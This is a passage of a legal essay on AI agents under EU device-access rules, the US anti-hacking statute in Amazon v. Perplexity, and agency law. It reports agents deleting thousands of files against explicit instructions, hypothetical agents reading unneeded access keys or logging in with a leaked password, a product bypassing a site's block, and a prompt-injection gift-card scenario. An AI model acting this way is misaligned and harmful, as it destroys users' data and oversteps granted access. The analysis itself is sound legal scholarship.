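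Microsoft's change from automatic to voluntary activation of Recall is legally important under this rule. The Board's broad notion of storage might cover Recall's screenshots, because Microsoft wrote the instructions that create them. An owner who switches Recall on after reading a clear explanation has probably consented or requested the service, while one who merely failed to find the off switch would have done neither. Either way, only the device user's consent or request counts under the article, so Ben's consent is enough and nobody has to ask Anna.

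### Software that arrives without asking

In the spring of 2026, the privacy researcher Alexander Hanff reported two cases in which AI companies had placed files on his computer without asking. One file was a connection that an agent could use and the other was a language model, but neither was itself an agent.

The first case concerned Claude Desktop, Anthropic's program for Apple computers. Malwarebytes, a security company, assessed a researcher's claims about it in *Researcher claims Claude Desktop installs “spyware” on macOS* (2026). The program writes a small configuration file into the folders of several browsers, including browsers that are not installed yet. The file specifies which program the browser should start when one of three named extensions requests it. With a matching extension, this connection lets Claude use the browser much as the owner would, reading pages, filling in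 forms and working in accounts where the owner is logged in. If the owner deletes the file, Claude Desktop recreates it at the next launch.

Hanff called this spyware. Malwarebytes thought the label unfair because the method is standard and the connection does nothing without the extension. But it agreed that the file gives attackers another possible way in and that Anthropic should have told users about it. This risk seems to matter because, in Anthropic's own tests of an agent in the Chrome browser, prompt injections succeeded in 23.6% of attempts without safeguards and 11.2% with them. Malwarebytes found no public reply from Anthropic and had asked the company for one.

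The second case concerned Google's Chrome browser. In *Google Chrome silently installs a 4 GB AI model on your device*, That Privacy Guy (Hanff's pen name) described a test in which an automated program visited websites using a new browser profile, with no person touching the mouse or keyboard. The computer's own log of file changes showed that Chrome created a folder on 24 April 2026 and, within 15 minutes, placed in it the four-gigabyte file for Gemini Nano, a small language model that runs on the device. Users had reported for more than a year that Chrome downloads the file again after they delete it.

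Google does not dispute that Chrome supplies the model. In a reply reproduced by PPC Land (2026), Google said that it had offered Gemini Nano since 2024, that the model detects scams and serves web developers without sending data to the cloud, and that a setting to remove it permanently had been rolling out since February 2026. By August, Google had expanded its help page to explain the downloads and state that they require 20 gigabytes of free disk space, as Mehrotra reported in *Google quietly rewrote Chrome's AI documentation* (2026). The security company TrendAI, in *The Browser Is Now an AI Runtime*, also found that Chrome installs the model without asking. It added that any website with an ordinary secure connection can then run the model, also without asking the user.

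Whether either company broke Article 5(3) depends mainly on whether the exception applies. The article covers both files because they are information on a user's device, whatever their size and even though they contain no personal data. Under *Planet49*, neither an off switch nor a help page counts as consent.

Google's best argument is that people who install a browser are asking for a safe one. Scam sites can vanish within ten minutes, too quickly for a central list to catch them, and a model on the device can examine the page at once without reporting it to Google. Hanff answers that Chrome works without the model. Indeed, Chrome installs it only on machines with powerful enough hardware, and everyone else browses without it. A model that a large share of users do not have is hard to call strictly necessary. It also supports writing aids that the owner of an untouched profile has plainly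 not requested.

However, if every new component needed consent, automatic updates might need it too, including those that repair security flaws. The directive has no express exception for updates. A regulator could distinguish between repairing the program the user chose and adding a separate one, but the boundary is not always obvious. According to PPC Land's summary, a German administrative court ruled in March 2025 that a website needed consent before loading Google Tag Manager, a tool that places a script on the visitor's device. The ruling supports Hanff's argument but does not settle it, because the case concerned a website and not an installed program.

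Anthropic would find it harder to rely on the exception. The exception covers services that the user has explicitly requested, and a file for a browser that is not on the machine cannot be necessary for any of them. Preparing the connection in advance would save a step for someone who installs a desktop chat program and may later want it to operate a browser. But asking the user once, when they first connected a browser, would have solved the problem.

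### A complaint without a regulator

Hanff complained about Claude Desktop to Malta's data protection authority on 27 April 2026. By his count, the program had written its files to his computer eighteen times since early March. His account on That Privacy Guy (2026) reproduces the authority's replies, which did not address whether Anthropic had broken the rule.

The Maltese authority passed the complaint to Ireland, where Anthropic has the subsidiary responsible for European users' data. This is normal under the GDPR, because the authority in the country of a company's main European base takes the lead. The ePrivacy Directive has no such system. The Maltese authority considered that it had jurisdiction under that directive only over companies established in Malta, and advised Hanff to take the ePrivacy part of the complaint to the Irish authority himself. Hanff expects the Irish authority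 to refuse it because his computer is in Malta.

He concludes that Malta has failed to implement the directive and that the European Commission should act against it. His argument has some weight, since EU law requires an effective remedy for the rights it creates, and a rule about devices protects very little if its enforcement depends on where the software company has its office. The Maltese authority replied that its national statute gives it no other basis for acting. Only one side has published the correspondence, and other countries may give their authorities broader powers. Still, the complaint shows that a rule that binds companies directly can fail because nobody enforces it.

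### The proposed reform

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing the rule as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. A new article in the GDPR would apply instead of Article 5(3) when reading or storing information on a private person's device involves personal data. Consent would still normally be required, but the exceptions would grow to include measuring a website's own audience and maintaining or restoring the security of a requested service or of the device used for it.

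Such a change could help Google, which could present scam detection as a security measure. It would help the writing aids less and would have no obvious benefit for Anthropic's connection file. It might also solve the Maltese problem for personal data, because the GDPR's system of lead authorities would then apply. A file without personal data, such as a language model on its own, could remain under the old article, so companies and regulators would first have to argue about which of the two applied.

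The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the proposal's text, and Article 5(3) remains unchanged until they do. In the second half of 2026, Ireland chaired the member states' negotiations and was still circulating proposals on data protection. *AI* (2026), by the Austrian privacy group noyb, criticises a leaked Irish proposal for putting AI companies' interests above fundamental rights.

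### A failing test and a folder of keys

Suppose a developer in France asks a coding agent to repair a failing test. The agent runs on her laptop, but the model runs on the vendor's servers. The agent opens the test and the program it checks. Then it opens a folder and reads all twelve of the access keys to her servers and accounts stored there. It repairs the test correctly and does nothing with the keys.

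Her laptop is terminal equipment, and the keys are information stored on it. Article 5(3) covers the keys even if they are not personal data, which is an advantage here because the GDPR might not apply to a key that belongs to a database.

The vendor could deny that it gained access, because the developer used the agent to read her own files, as she would use a text editor. That argument would work if the model ran on the laptop and sent nothing out. In this case, the model on the vendor's server generated a request for the folder, and the vendor's program read it and sent the contents back. That looks very much like the active steps the European Data Protection Board describes. The vendor's position would be stronger if the developer had written the surrounding program herself and only rented the model, since her own software would then control what was sent.

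If the vendor did gain access, it needs either consent or the exception. The developer explicitly requested a service, but it is harder to decide which service. She asked for one test to pass. A vendor would like to define the service as "help with anything on this computer", which would make almost every file relevant. In a 2012 opinion on cookies, the EU's data protection authorities proposed checking whether the function the user asked for would be unavailable without the particular storage or access. Reading the test and the program easily meets that condition.

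Whether the exception covers the keys depends on why the test failed. If the program rounded a price incorrectly, the keys were irrelevant and the exception does not cover the folder. If a database login failed, the agent had a reason to read the key for that database, but not the other eleven. Even reading that key may not have been strictly necessary, because the agent could have run a command that used the key and reported only whether the login worked, so that the secret never left the laptop.

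The vendor can fairly object that an agent, like a human programmer, has to look through files to find the cause, so it could not follow a rule that allowed it to open only files that later proved relevant. The exception should therefore depend on the information the agent had when it opened the file. An error message that names a settings file justifies opening that file. An agent that is only exploring has no such justification for opening a folder called "keys", and the folder's name is itself a reason to stop.

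The remaining ground for lawful access is consent. If the agent asked whether it could read the folder and the developer agreed, the access was lawful. If she had approved the whole project folder at the start and the keys were inside it, the vendor can argue that she consented, but the argument is weak if nothing told her that secrets would be sent to its servers. Many agents also have a mode that skips all questions. Switching it on is an active step, but it is doubtful that one click counts as specific and informed consent to reading files that neither she nor the vendor had in mind.

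In the most ordinary case, then, reading the keys falls outside the exception, and the vendor has to rely on consent that may not be sufficient. This conclusion applies the Board's guidelines by analogy, since the Board wrote them with tracking techniques and connected appliances in mind, but it leads to much the same limit that Wehage drew from German contract law. The user's request determines what the agent may read, and the agent may not read more just because that would be convenient.

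### What the authorities expect of agents

Data protection authorities reach a similar result where personal data are involved. The ICO says organisations should not give an agent access to information "just because it might be useful in the future". They need a justifiable reason for each kind of access. The ICO compares this to the security principle of least privilege, under which a program gets only the permissions it needs. It also warns against defining an agent's purpose so broadly that it covers every possible operation. This warning would apply to a vendor that described its service as "help with anything".

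The companies and experts the ICO consulted did not agree on how to apply the principle. Some favoured giving an agent little access at first and more as it proves reliable. Others wanted wide access from the start because an agent that knows the context works better. The ICO accepts that too little access would limit what agents can do, but it still puts the burden on organisations to find tools that manage access. Among the controls it mentions are masking personal details and having the agent ask a person before it opens them. (Separate accounts for agents serve the same end.)

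Consent may be a poor basis for processing especially sensitive information, such as health data. The ICO thinks valid explicit consent will be hard to obtain unless people have a genuine choice, for instance because the service also works properly without that information. An agent built into a phone's operating system that needs to see the whole screen would struggle to meet this condition.

The AEPD's guidance addresses organisations that use agents to process personal data. Its recommendations include fine-grained limits on data, human supervision of the highest-impact tools, reversible actions and a fixed maximum number of steps. It expressly excludes agents that people use at home, though it notes that these may also raise legal questions. Agents built into private phones and laptops therefore fall largely outside its advice.

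Ireland's Data Protection Commission matters most for those agents because many of the large technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland. The Commission said in its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026), published on 4 December, that it had been in contact in recent weeks with several global companies about agents, other personalised tools and the training of the models behind them. It was acting as their lead authority under the GDPR, but that role does not make it the lead authority under Article 5(3).

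## Amazon v. Perplexity: who enters a system when an agent does

The EU's rule on device access protects the machine an agent runs on. But a shopping agent also has to use other people's machines, and their owners may object even if the user is happy with the agent. Amazon objected to an agent made by the AI search company Perplexity and sued under the main US anti-hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). On 4 August 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, sided with Perplexity. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes the court as the first federal appeals court to consider how the statute applies to agents.

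### How Comet shops

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an optional agent that the court called the Assistant. Suppose a customer who is logged in to Amazon asks it to buy a phone charger. The Assistant takes screenshots of the browser window and sends them to Perplexity's servers, where software analyses them and returns instructions, such as which link to open next. The browser on the customer's computer follows the instructions and requests the next page from Amazon, and the cycle repeats until the order is complete. The judges observed that the Assistant "cannot operate wholly independently", because it needs both the user's direction and the servers' instructions (quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *9th Circuit reverses injunction*, 2026).

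The court accepted that Perplexity's servers do not contact Amazon's directly. According to Digital Commerce 360 (2025), Perplexity also said on its blog that login details stay on the customer's device. Amazon therefore receives requests from the customer's own computer and account, much as if the customer were clicking. But Perplexity's servers determine the clicks and receive images of the customer's account pages.

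### Amazon's objection

Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed to use the store, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. Amazon wanted agents to identify themselves. A browser normally sends each website it visits a short label, the user-agent string, which names the program. A distinct label would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant, but Perplexity declined to use one.

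According to Amazon's complaint, as reported in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon put up a technical barrier against Comet on 19 August 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got around it. Amazon contacted Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, twice in September, sent a formal demand to stop on 31 October, and sued a few days later.

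In that demand, Amazon (2025) said that Comet made the shopping experience worse, for example by not offering customers the option of adding a product to a delivery already on its way. Amazon also objected that Perplexity's terms gave Perplexity broad rights to collect passwords, payment methods and shopping histories while disclaiming responsibility for their security. This does not contradict Perplexity's statement about login details, because a company can reserve a right it doesn't use. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Amazon sues Perplexity for alleged violations of Computer Fraud & Abuse Act* (2025) reports that, in its complaint, Amazon compared Perplexity to any other intruder who goes where the owner has told them not to, and added that using "code rather than a lockpick" made no difference.

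Perplexity answered that Amazon wanted people to see its advertisements and sponsored results. In a post quoted by Customer Experience Dive, Perplexity also said that Amazon "does not believe in your right to hire labor".

### What the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids

Congress passed the CFAA in 1986. Its broadest provision applies to whoever "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization or exceeds authorized access" and thereby obtains information from a protected computer, which includes almost any computer connected to the internet. Someone exceeds authorized access by entering a computer with permission and then using that access to obtain or alter information they are not entitled to obtain or alter.

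Other provisions deal with damage, which the statute defines as "any impairment to the integrity or availability" of data, a program or a system, using "integrity" in the security sense. But getting into a system without damaging it can also be an offence if the intruder obtains information, so the statute also protects some of what the German court protected under its constitutional sense of the word.

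The same wording applies to criminal charges and civil suits. A company that sues must usually also show that the violation cost it at least $5,000 within a year, for instance in staff time spent investigating and repairing the system.

The Supreme Court narrowed the statute in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money from an acquaintance to look up a licence plate in a police database. This broke his department's rules, but the Court held 6–3 that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because he was entitled to use the database. The Court compared access to a gate that is either up or down for a given person and a given part of the system. If the gate is up, a bad motive doesn't make the entry a crime under the statute. The Court did not decide whether only technical barriers count as gates or whether contracts and policies can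 count too.

The precedent that helped Amazon most was the Ninth Circuit's own decision in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power ran a website that brought together a person's contacts from several social networks. In 2008 it offered users $100 for recruiting friends and, with their permission, used their Facebook accounts to send invitations. Facebook sent Power a letter telling it to stop and blocked its internet addresses, but Power switched to others. The court held that the users' permission had been enough at first, but not after Facebook expressly refused access. The judges compared this to someone who borrows the key to a friend's safe deposit box and arrives at the bank with a shotgun. The bank may throw the visitor out even though the friend's permission still stands. The judges added that breaking a website's terms of use does not by itself violate the statute.

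### The injunction of March 2026

On 9 March 2026, District Judge Maxine Chesney in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. Yona explains in *Legal Fight Between Amazon and Perplexity Could Shape AI Agent Shoppers* that the court found Perplexity had probably entered password-protected accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. The facts closely resemble those in Power. In both cases, users gave permission, the website's owner refused in writing and put up a block, and the outside company found a way round it.

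The order had little practical effect because it was on hold by 2 April (Law360, *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order*, 2026). By then Perplexity had also filed its opening brief on appeal, in which it argued that a customer who shops through the agent does the same thing as one who uses any other browser. At the hearing in June, one judge worried about "unintended consequences" if the court applied a decades-old statute to agents (Riley, *9th Circ. Fears Unknowns In Amazon's Fight With Perplexity AI*, 2026).

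### The tool theory

Judge Milan Smith, writing for the three appeal judges, held that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers at all. Access is an earlier element of the offence, so the court did not decide whether Amazon's refusal outweighed the customers' permission.

The statute punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, and Smith read that word to mean a person. The Assistant, "however advanced", is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". In *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court used "access" to mean entering a computer system or part of one. The customer's browser sent the requests to Amazon, and Perplexity's servers communicated only with the customer's computer. The customer therefore entered Amazon's system with the Assistant's help.

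The first step, treating the Assistant as a tool rather than a person, doesn't settle who used it to enter. It could have been the customer who asked for a charger or the company whose servers chose each click. A company can be a "whoever", since the definition the judges quoted from elsewhere in the federal criminal code expressly includes companies. The conclusion that the customer entered depends on the second step, and so on the route the messages took.

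The court used the same fact to distinguish *Power Ventures*. Power had directly caused messages to go out on Facebook, and the 2016 judges had assumed that this was access because the parties were arguing about authorization. The court also considered *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), where a district judge found that a browser extension did not access Facebook's servers by collecting data Facebook had already sent to the user's computer. Unlike that extension, the Assistant causes new requests to go out, but neither developer's own servers contacted the website.

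Smith also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in favour of the accused. The rule applies even in a civil suit like Amazon's, because the statute must have the same meaning in civil and criminal cases. The judges thought Amazon's reading would take the statute far from its purpose of stopping hackers and might "expose users themselves to criminal liability".

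This last concern is awkward for the court's theory that the user is the one who enters. If Amazon has publicly said that agents may not enter, a customer who sends one might seem to be entering without authorization. *Van Buren* mostly resolves this. In that case's terms, the gate is up because Amazon lets the customer into the account. A customer who enters by a method Amazon dislikes has broken a condition of use, which *Power Ventures* holds is not hacking by itself. The customer's position would be worse if Amazon had closed the account and the customer used an agent to get back in.

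Amazon's claim under a similar California statute failed for the same reason. That law defines access more broadly, but the court held that it too applies to the person who accesses a system or causes the access. Perplexity's instructions arguably caused each request to Amazon, so this part of the decision is harder to defend.

A preliminary injunction also depends on the harm each side would suffer while the case is pending. *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, reports that the judges found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Much of it concerned the risk that the Assistant might not choose the best product or price, and Amazon's security concerns did not convince the judges.

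### What Amazon can still do

Smith wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." The decision covers two anti-hacking statutes, one agent and the facts known at an early stage of the case. The court expressly left open whether Perplexity might be liable for the Assistant's actions in tort, the civil law of wrongs other than breach of contract. In a footnote, the court added that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

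The outcome could be different for a company that exercises more control over its agent or whose servers contact the website. Some agents use a browser that runs in the maker's data centre. A customer can order the same charger with the same instruction, but the request reaches Amazon from the maker's machine, so the ruling may not protect the maker. It seems arbitrary for the legality of a purchase to depend on which machine sends the request, although the rule gives engineers something definite to design around.

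A company that defeats a hacking claim can still be liable for breach of contract. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*, the Ninth Circuit held in 2022 that collecting data from publicly visible profiles was probably not access without authorization. According to Ropes & Gray, the district court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with hiQ accepting a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction.

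Amazon's conditions bind its customers most clearly. Amazon would find it harder to hold Perplexity to them unless Perplexity accepted them too, though Amazon could argue that Perplexity induced its customers to break a contract. Amazon would have little reason to sue an individual shopper, since a customer who bought one charger through an agent has caused almost no loss. Closing the account would be cheaper than suing and would hurt the customer more.

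On 18 August Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider. Amazon argued in its petition that the ruling had weakened website owners' ability to set terms for "powerful, fast-evolving, and potentially destructive AI agents", as MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* (2026) reported. The court rejected the request on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

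*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 21 September that Amazon had filed an amended complaint, was now relying on contract law, and had accused Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with evidence from Perplexity's own servers. The accusation could matter a great deal, because the appeal depended on what those servers did. A finding that they had contacted Amazon directly would remove the main difference between Perplexity and Power.

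The same weekend, Amazon began blocking Meta's agent, Muse, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from it. Shoppers who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that an unauthorized agent was violating the conditions they had agreed to. *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reported that Amazon gave security, privacy and transparency as its reasons. Amazon says that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. When Meta launched Muse, it said the agent uses such details from secure storage without being able to see them. An owner who can recognise an agent can block it without going to court, which is why so much of the dispute with Perplexity was about whether its agent should identify itself.

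### The argument for choosing one's own agent

Under the German test of legitimate control, the customer's laptop is the customer's own system. Control of a computer would mean little if it did not include the choice of software. People already use browsers that block advertisements, fill in passwords or read pages aloud, and the websites they visit did not approve these programs. On this view, the Assistant is another such program, and Amazon has no say over what happens on the customer's side of the connection once it has sent its pages to the customer's screen.

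The digital rights group EFF, with Firefox maker Mozilla and others, put a technical version of this argument to the court in *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026). The CFAA requires unauthorized access, and EFF's comment on the ruling repeats the brief's main point that users operate the tool, so Perplexity does not itself access Amazon.

A second group of supporters was concerned about research. The ACLU joined the Knight First Amendment Institute, which defends free speech, in *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026). The institute explains in its summary of the brief that journalists and researchers often study online platforms with tools that users voluntarily allow into their accounts. A newspaper might, for example, ask readers to install an extension that records which political advertisements a social network shows them. If the network's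 refusal were enough to make using the extension a federal offence, the network could end the investigation by sending a letter.

Both arguments are strong objections to using a hacking statute. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reaches a similar conclusion without considering who accessed the system. Its *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* concedes that Perplexity may not have behaved well, but argues that after *Van Buren* the CFAA does not cover conduct that is wrong only because it breaks a contract.

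It is less clear that they establish a right to delegate. If there were such a right, courts could presume that an agent may do whatever the account holder may do in person, unless the website has a good reason to object. For example, an agent could look at past orders because the customer may. One advantage is that the presumption doesn't depend on the route of the messages. It would also give an agent no more access than the customer has, so it would not let the agent into another customer's account.

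Delegating an act often changes it. A concert hall that lets each customer buy four tickets has assumed that customers are people with limited time. An agent can try for tickets every second, all night, and a thousand customters can each send one. Commenting on McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the law professor Eric Goldman recalls a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster successfully sued RMG, whose software helped ticket brokers buy up scarce seats. Goldman wonders whether the Ninth Circuit's reasoning would now let Ticketmaster sue only the brokers, or whether the older case suggests that Amazon should win on a different legal theory. A presumption in favour of delegation would have to give way in cases like this, and courts would then have to examine each website's reasons.

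### The argument for the owner of the site

Amazon's servers belong to Amazon as plainly as the laptop belongs to the customer. Amazon decides which pages they serve, pays when they fail, and has to answer to customers whose accounts are misused. It clearly refused Perplexity several times. Owning a system should include the power to exclude unwanted programs, which is the same power a laptop's owner relies on against spyware.

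The strongest practical reason for labelling agents is security. Companies look for stolen accounts by checking for behaviour that doesn't match the customer's. An unlabelled agent makes this harder because it clicks differently from its user, and a hijacked agent looks the same as one working properly. A prompt injection in a product review could tell an agent to send a gift card to a stranger. The order would come from the customer's computer with the correct password, so Amazon would see nothing wrong until the customer asked for a refund.

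Amazon also argues from ordinary business practice. In the statement on Muse that Constantin quotes, its spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which the spokesperson said should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison is partly fair, but Amazon, unlike most restaurants, competes with the services it would exclude. It sells advertisements in its store and offers its own shopping assistants, so a power to exclude agents would also let it exclude competitors. The appeal judges thought that an injunction would "impair consumer choice".

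Goldman sees merit on both sides. Server operators need the power to refuse access to fend off attacks, but they will predictably claim more of it than they need. If every website operator could make its preferences about access legally binding, people might have to research whether they were allowed to visit each site.

Requiring agents to identify themselves would address much of the security concern, because Amazon could then apply stricter checks to them or limit what they may buy without confirmation. But identification would also make agents easy to block, so a legislature or court would still need to decide when a system's owner may refuse them. Competition and consumer law seem better suited to that question than a statute written to stop hacking.

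The German right does not resolve the conflict either. It could cover an order history on a shop's servers, but nothing in the case law obliges the shop to admit whatever software the customer sends. German criminal law would probably not prohibit Comet's access, since the offence of data espionage concerns data not meant for the offender, and a customer's order history is meant for the customer.

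### An agent that nobody sent

In Amazon's case, the customer wanted the Assistant to go to Amazon. The tool theory is much harder to apply if an agent enters a system its user never had in mind.

Suppose the owner of a small workshop asks an agent for the best price on a batch of valves. One supplier shows its trade prices only to registered dealers. The agent finds a dealer's password in a document left online by mistake, logs in, and reads the price list. It reports the lowest price, and the owner places an order. The owner has no account with that supplier, so in the language of *Van Buren* the gate was down, meaning the owner was not entitled to access the price list.

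If the route of the messages decides who had access, the owner entered the supplier's system, because the requests came from the owner's browser. But the Ninth Circuit described a user who had the agent carry out specific acts on a specific site. Here the owner asked for a price and didn't know about the password, so it is a stretch to say that the owner was using the agent to enter the dealers' area.

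Even if the owner did gain access, it was not intentional. The original 1984 federal offence required only that a person act "knowingly". Congress changed the word to "intentionally" in 1986 so that the law would not apply to people who accidentally enter somebody else's files. The owner meant to search for prices, not to enter a closed area, so a prosecutor would have no case.

The agent's maker had more influence on what happened, because its servers produced the instruction to use the password. Ropes & Gray and Cooley both read the decision as leaving room for liability where an agent is more autonomous. Greater autonomy makes it easier to say that the maker, rather than the user, had access, but it does not establish intent. Nobody at the company knew of the supplier or its price list. If testers had seen the agent use found passwords in one job out of a thousand, releasing it anyway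 might be reckless, but recklessness about entering a system is not an intention to enter it.

In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer, partly by guessing passwords. It spread much faster than he had expected and disabled machines across the early internet. Morris did not pick the individual machines, and he had not wanted to damage them. A federal appeals court nevertheless upheld his conviction under the CFAA in *United States v. Morris* (1991), because he had intended the program to enter computers he had no permission to use. The law did not require that he also intend the damage.

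*Morris* supports the tool theory in one respect. A program can act on its own for days and remain the tool of the person who released it, provided that person wanted the kind of entry it made. But the case also casts doubt on the weight the Ninth Circuit gave the route. Most of the machines Morris's program reached got it from other victims, and it would be absurd to say that those victims accessed the next machine. A better reason for the result in Amazon's case is that the customer chose to visit the store, was allowed to be there, and asked for the purchase. That reason would also protect a customer whose agent runs in a data centre, and it would not make the workshop owner responsible for the stolen password.

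Small changes in the facts can restore the intent. If the owner reads the agent's log, sees how it got the price and tells it to check again next week, the second entry is intentional. Intent is less clear if the owner asks for the dealers' prices and adds that they don't want to know how the agent gets them, since courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. If a competitor planted the password with an instruction to use it, the competitor intended the entry, though no one else did, and used the agent as a tool to carry it out.

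Without such facts, the supplier may have very little legal recourse. A civil suit under the CFAA requires a violation of the statute, including the necessary intent. The statute also bars CFAA claims for the "negligent design or manufacture" of software, which is close to what the supplier would want to allege against the maker. The supplier could in principle sue for trespass to chattels, meaning interference with someone's movable property. But the Supreme Court of California held in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003) that unwanted electronic messages are not a trespass unless they damage the computer system or impair its functioning, and reading a price list does neither. Agency law, which can hold people responsible for what others do on their behalf, might cover some of these cases.

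Germany's data espionage offence has the same gap because it also requires intent. In either country, the supplier would be in a stronger position if the agent had deleted the price list as well as reading it, because the supplier could then point to a loss and ask who had been careless. The hacking offences would still require a person who meant to break in.

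## Deleted files: damage by an agent the user had let in

Unlike Amazon, which could point to a refusal, most people who lose files to an agent installed it themselves, gave it access to their disk and set it a task. In September 2026 a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds.

### A folder that led somewhere else

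The developer, whom the agent called Craig, was repairing software that analyses historical data on stock options. According to InternetUA's *Я щось зламав* (2026), he told Claude Code to copy the files it needed, correct and test the copies, and leave the original working files alone. He gave it eleven jobs, and the first ten went well. The last was to rebuild the "mirror", a duplicate of the project for testing repairs.

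*«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026) gives the fullest account of what happened next. An existing script could not refresh the mirror in place, so the agent wrote a new one to delete the old mirror. The old mirror contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like ordinary folders but point to folders elsewhere on the disk. If the mirror had a junction called "prices", opening it would show the live project's price files, although the mirror held no copy of them.

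A program removes a junction safely by deleting the pointer and leaving its target untouched. According to the developer's analysis, the agent's script instead left the junctions in place, followed them as if they were subfolders, and erased the files in the folders they pointed to. The mistake would have been easy to miss because a file reached through a junction appears to have a path inside the mirror.

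The script logged 55,550 deletions. Of these, 7,332 were in the old mirror, and the developer attributes the other 48,218 to the live project. The script also damaged the project's history, which a program called Git keeps in a hidden folder next to the files. Git's index, a list of file names, survived, but the stored contents did not, so Git could still list thousands of files but not restore them.

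After the script had finished, the agent wrote, "Craig, stop and read this. I broke something." Other users suggested file recovery programs and Windows shadow copies, which are disk snapshots the system can keep, but no report mentions the developer recovering anything. He admitted that he had no current copy on a remote server. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes the file history as unrecoverable.

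Nearly all of this comes from the developer's own account. His post has since disappeared from Reddit, TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* uses the word "allegedly", and Antipov notes that nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss. The log is better evidence than memory, but the developer worked out the split between old and live files himself. The mechanism is credible, since a badly written deletion script can follow junctions whoever writes it.

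### Other deletions

In August a user asked Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, to make a backup. According to *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* (Tom's Hardware), the agent mistook the user's profile folder for a misplaced backup, deleted it and replied, "Sorry, typo." This account, too, is based on a Reddit post. The poster reported losing an "entire drive", but the command shown in the article applies only to the profile folder.

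In October the Swedish edition of the TV competition *The Challenge* lost its finished edit weeks before broadcast. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* reports that unnamed sources who spoke to the newspaper Aftonbladet blamed an AI agent with access to the production server. The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed "the human factor". The backup had failed but the raw footage survived, so the producers have to edit the season again.

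In November William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in some old lecture notes and went to lunch. Claude deleted a year of constitutional law notes and his current syllabus. PC Format's *Masz prawo być zły* (2026) prints the agent's message that the files could not be restored, but Baude later restored them from Dropbox. The evidence is his own account, though he gave it under his name and published the message.

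In several of these cases, the agent was cleaning up and misidentified what it was deleting. *Coding Agent Horror Stories*, a blog post by the software company Docker, describes a clearer example from November 2025. Claude Code had created a folder named "~" by mistake and later tried to remove it. On the command line, "~" is also shorthand for the user's home directory, so the command deleted the home directory instead.

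### Did the user authorise the deletion?

A user who gives an agent full access to a disk makes such a deletion possible, but does not thereby permit it. Similarly, a cleaner with a key to a house can reach everything in it but is not allowed to burn the letters in the desk.

Agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, has developed rules for drawing this line. The person who gives the instructions is the principal, and the one who carries them out is the agent. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, explain the American rules for computer scientists. An agent has express authority to do what the principal has asked for, and implied authority to do what the agent reasonably understands to be necessary for the task. If a principal asks for a document to be sent by overnight mail and names no courier, the agent may choose one. But if the principal has set a limit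 of $100 and the agent spends $150, the agent has exceeded both kinds of authority and may have to pay the extra $50.

The developer in the September case expressly authorised Claude Code to rebuild the mirror. Rebuilding it involved deleting the old one, so the agent had implied authority to do that and to write a script for it. But the developer had also told it to leave the original files alone, so it had neither express nor implied authority for the 48,218 deletions, which went against his express instruction.

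One can object that the agent had authority for the whole job and did it badly. A roofer who drops a tile on the client's car has been careless but has not exceeded any authority. The September deletion looks more like carelessness too, because the agent was mistaken about what lay behind the junctions, not about what the developer wanted. The distinction makes little difference between a principal and a human agent, since the agent can owe compensation on either ground. It matters more when the files belong to someone else, because an employer normally has to pay for damage that an employee causes by doing assigned work carelessly, but not if the employee was pursuing some purpose of their own.

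Baude's case is simpler, because changing page numbers does not require deleting a syllabus. An express limit can make a case just as clear. Docker recounts that the investor Nick Davidov used Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, to organise his wife's desktop shortly after its launch in January 2026. He gave it permission to delete only temporary Office files, and it deleted a folder holding 15 years of family photographs.

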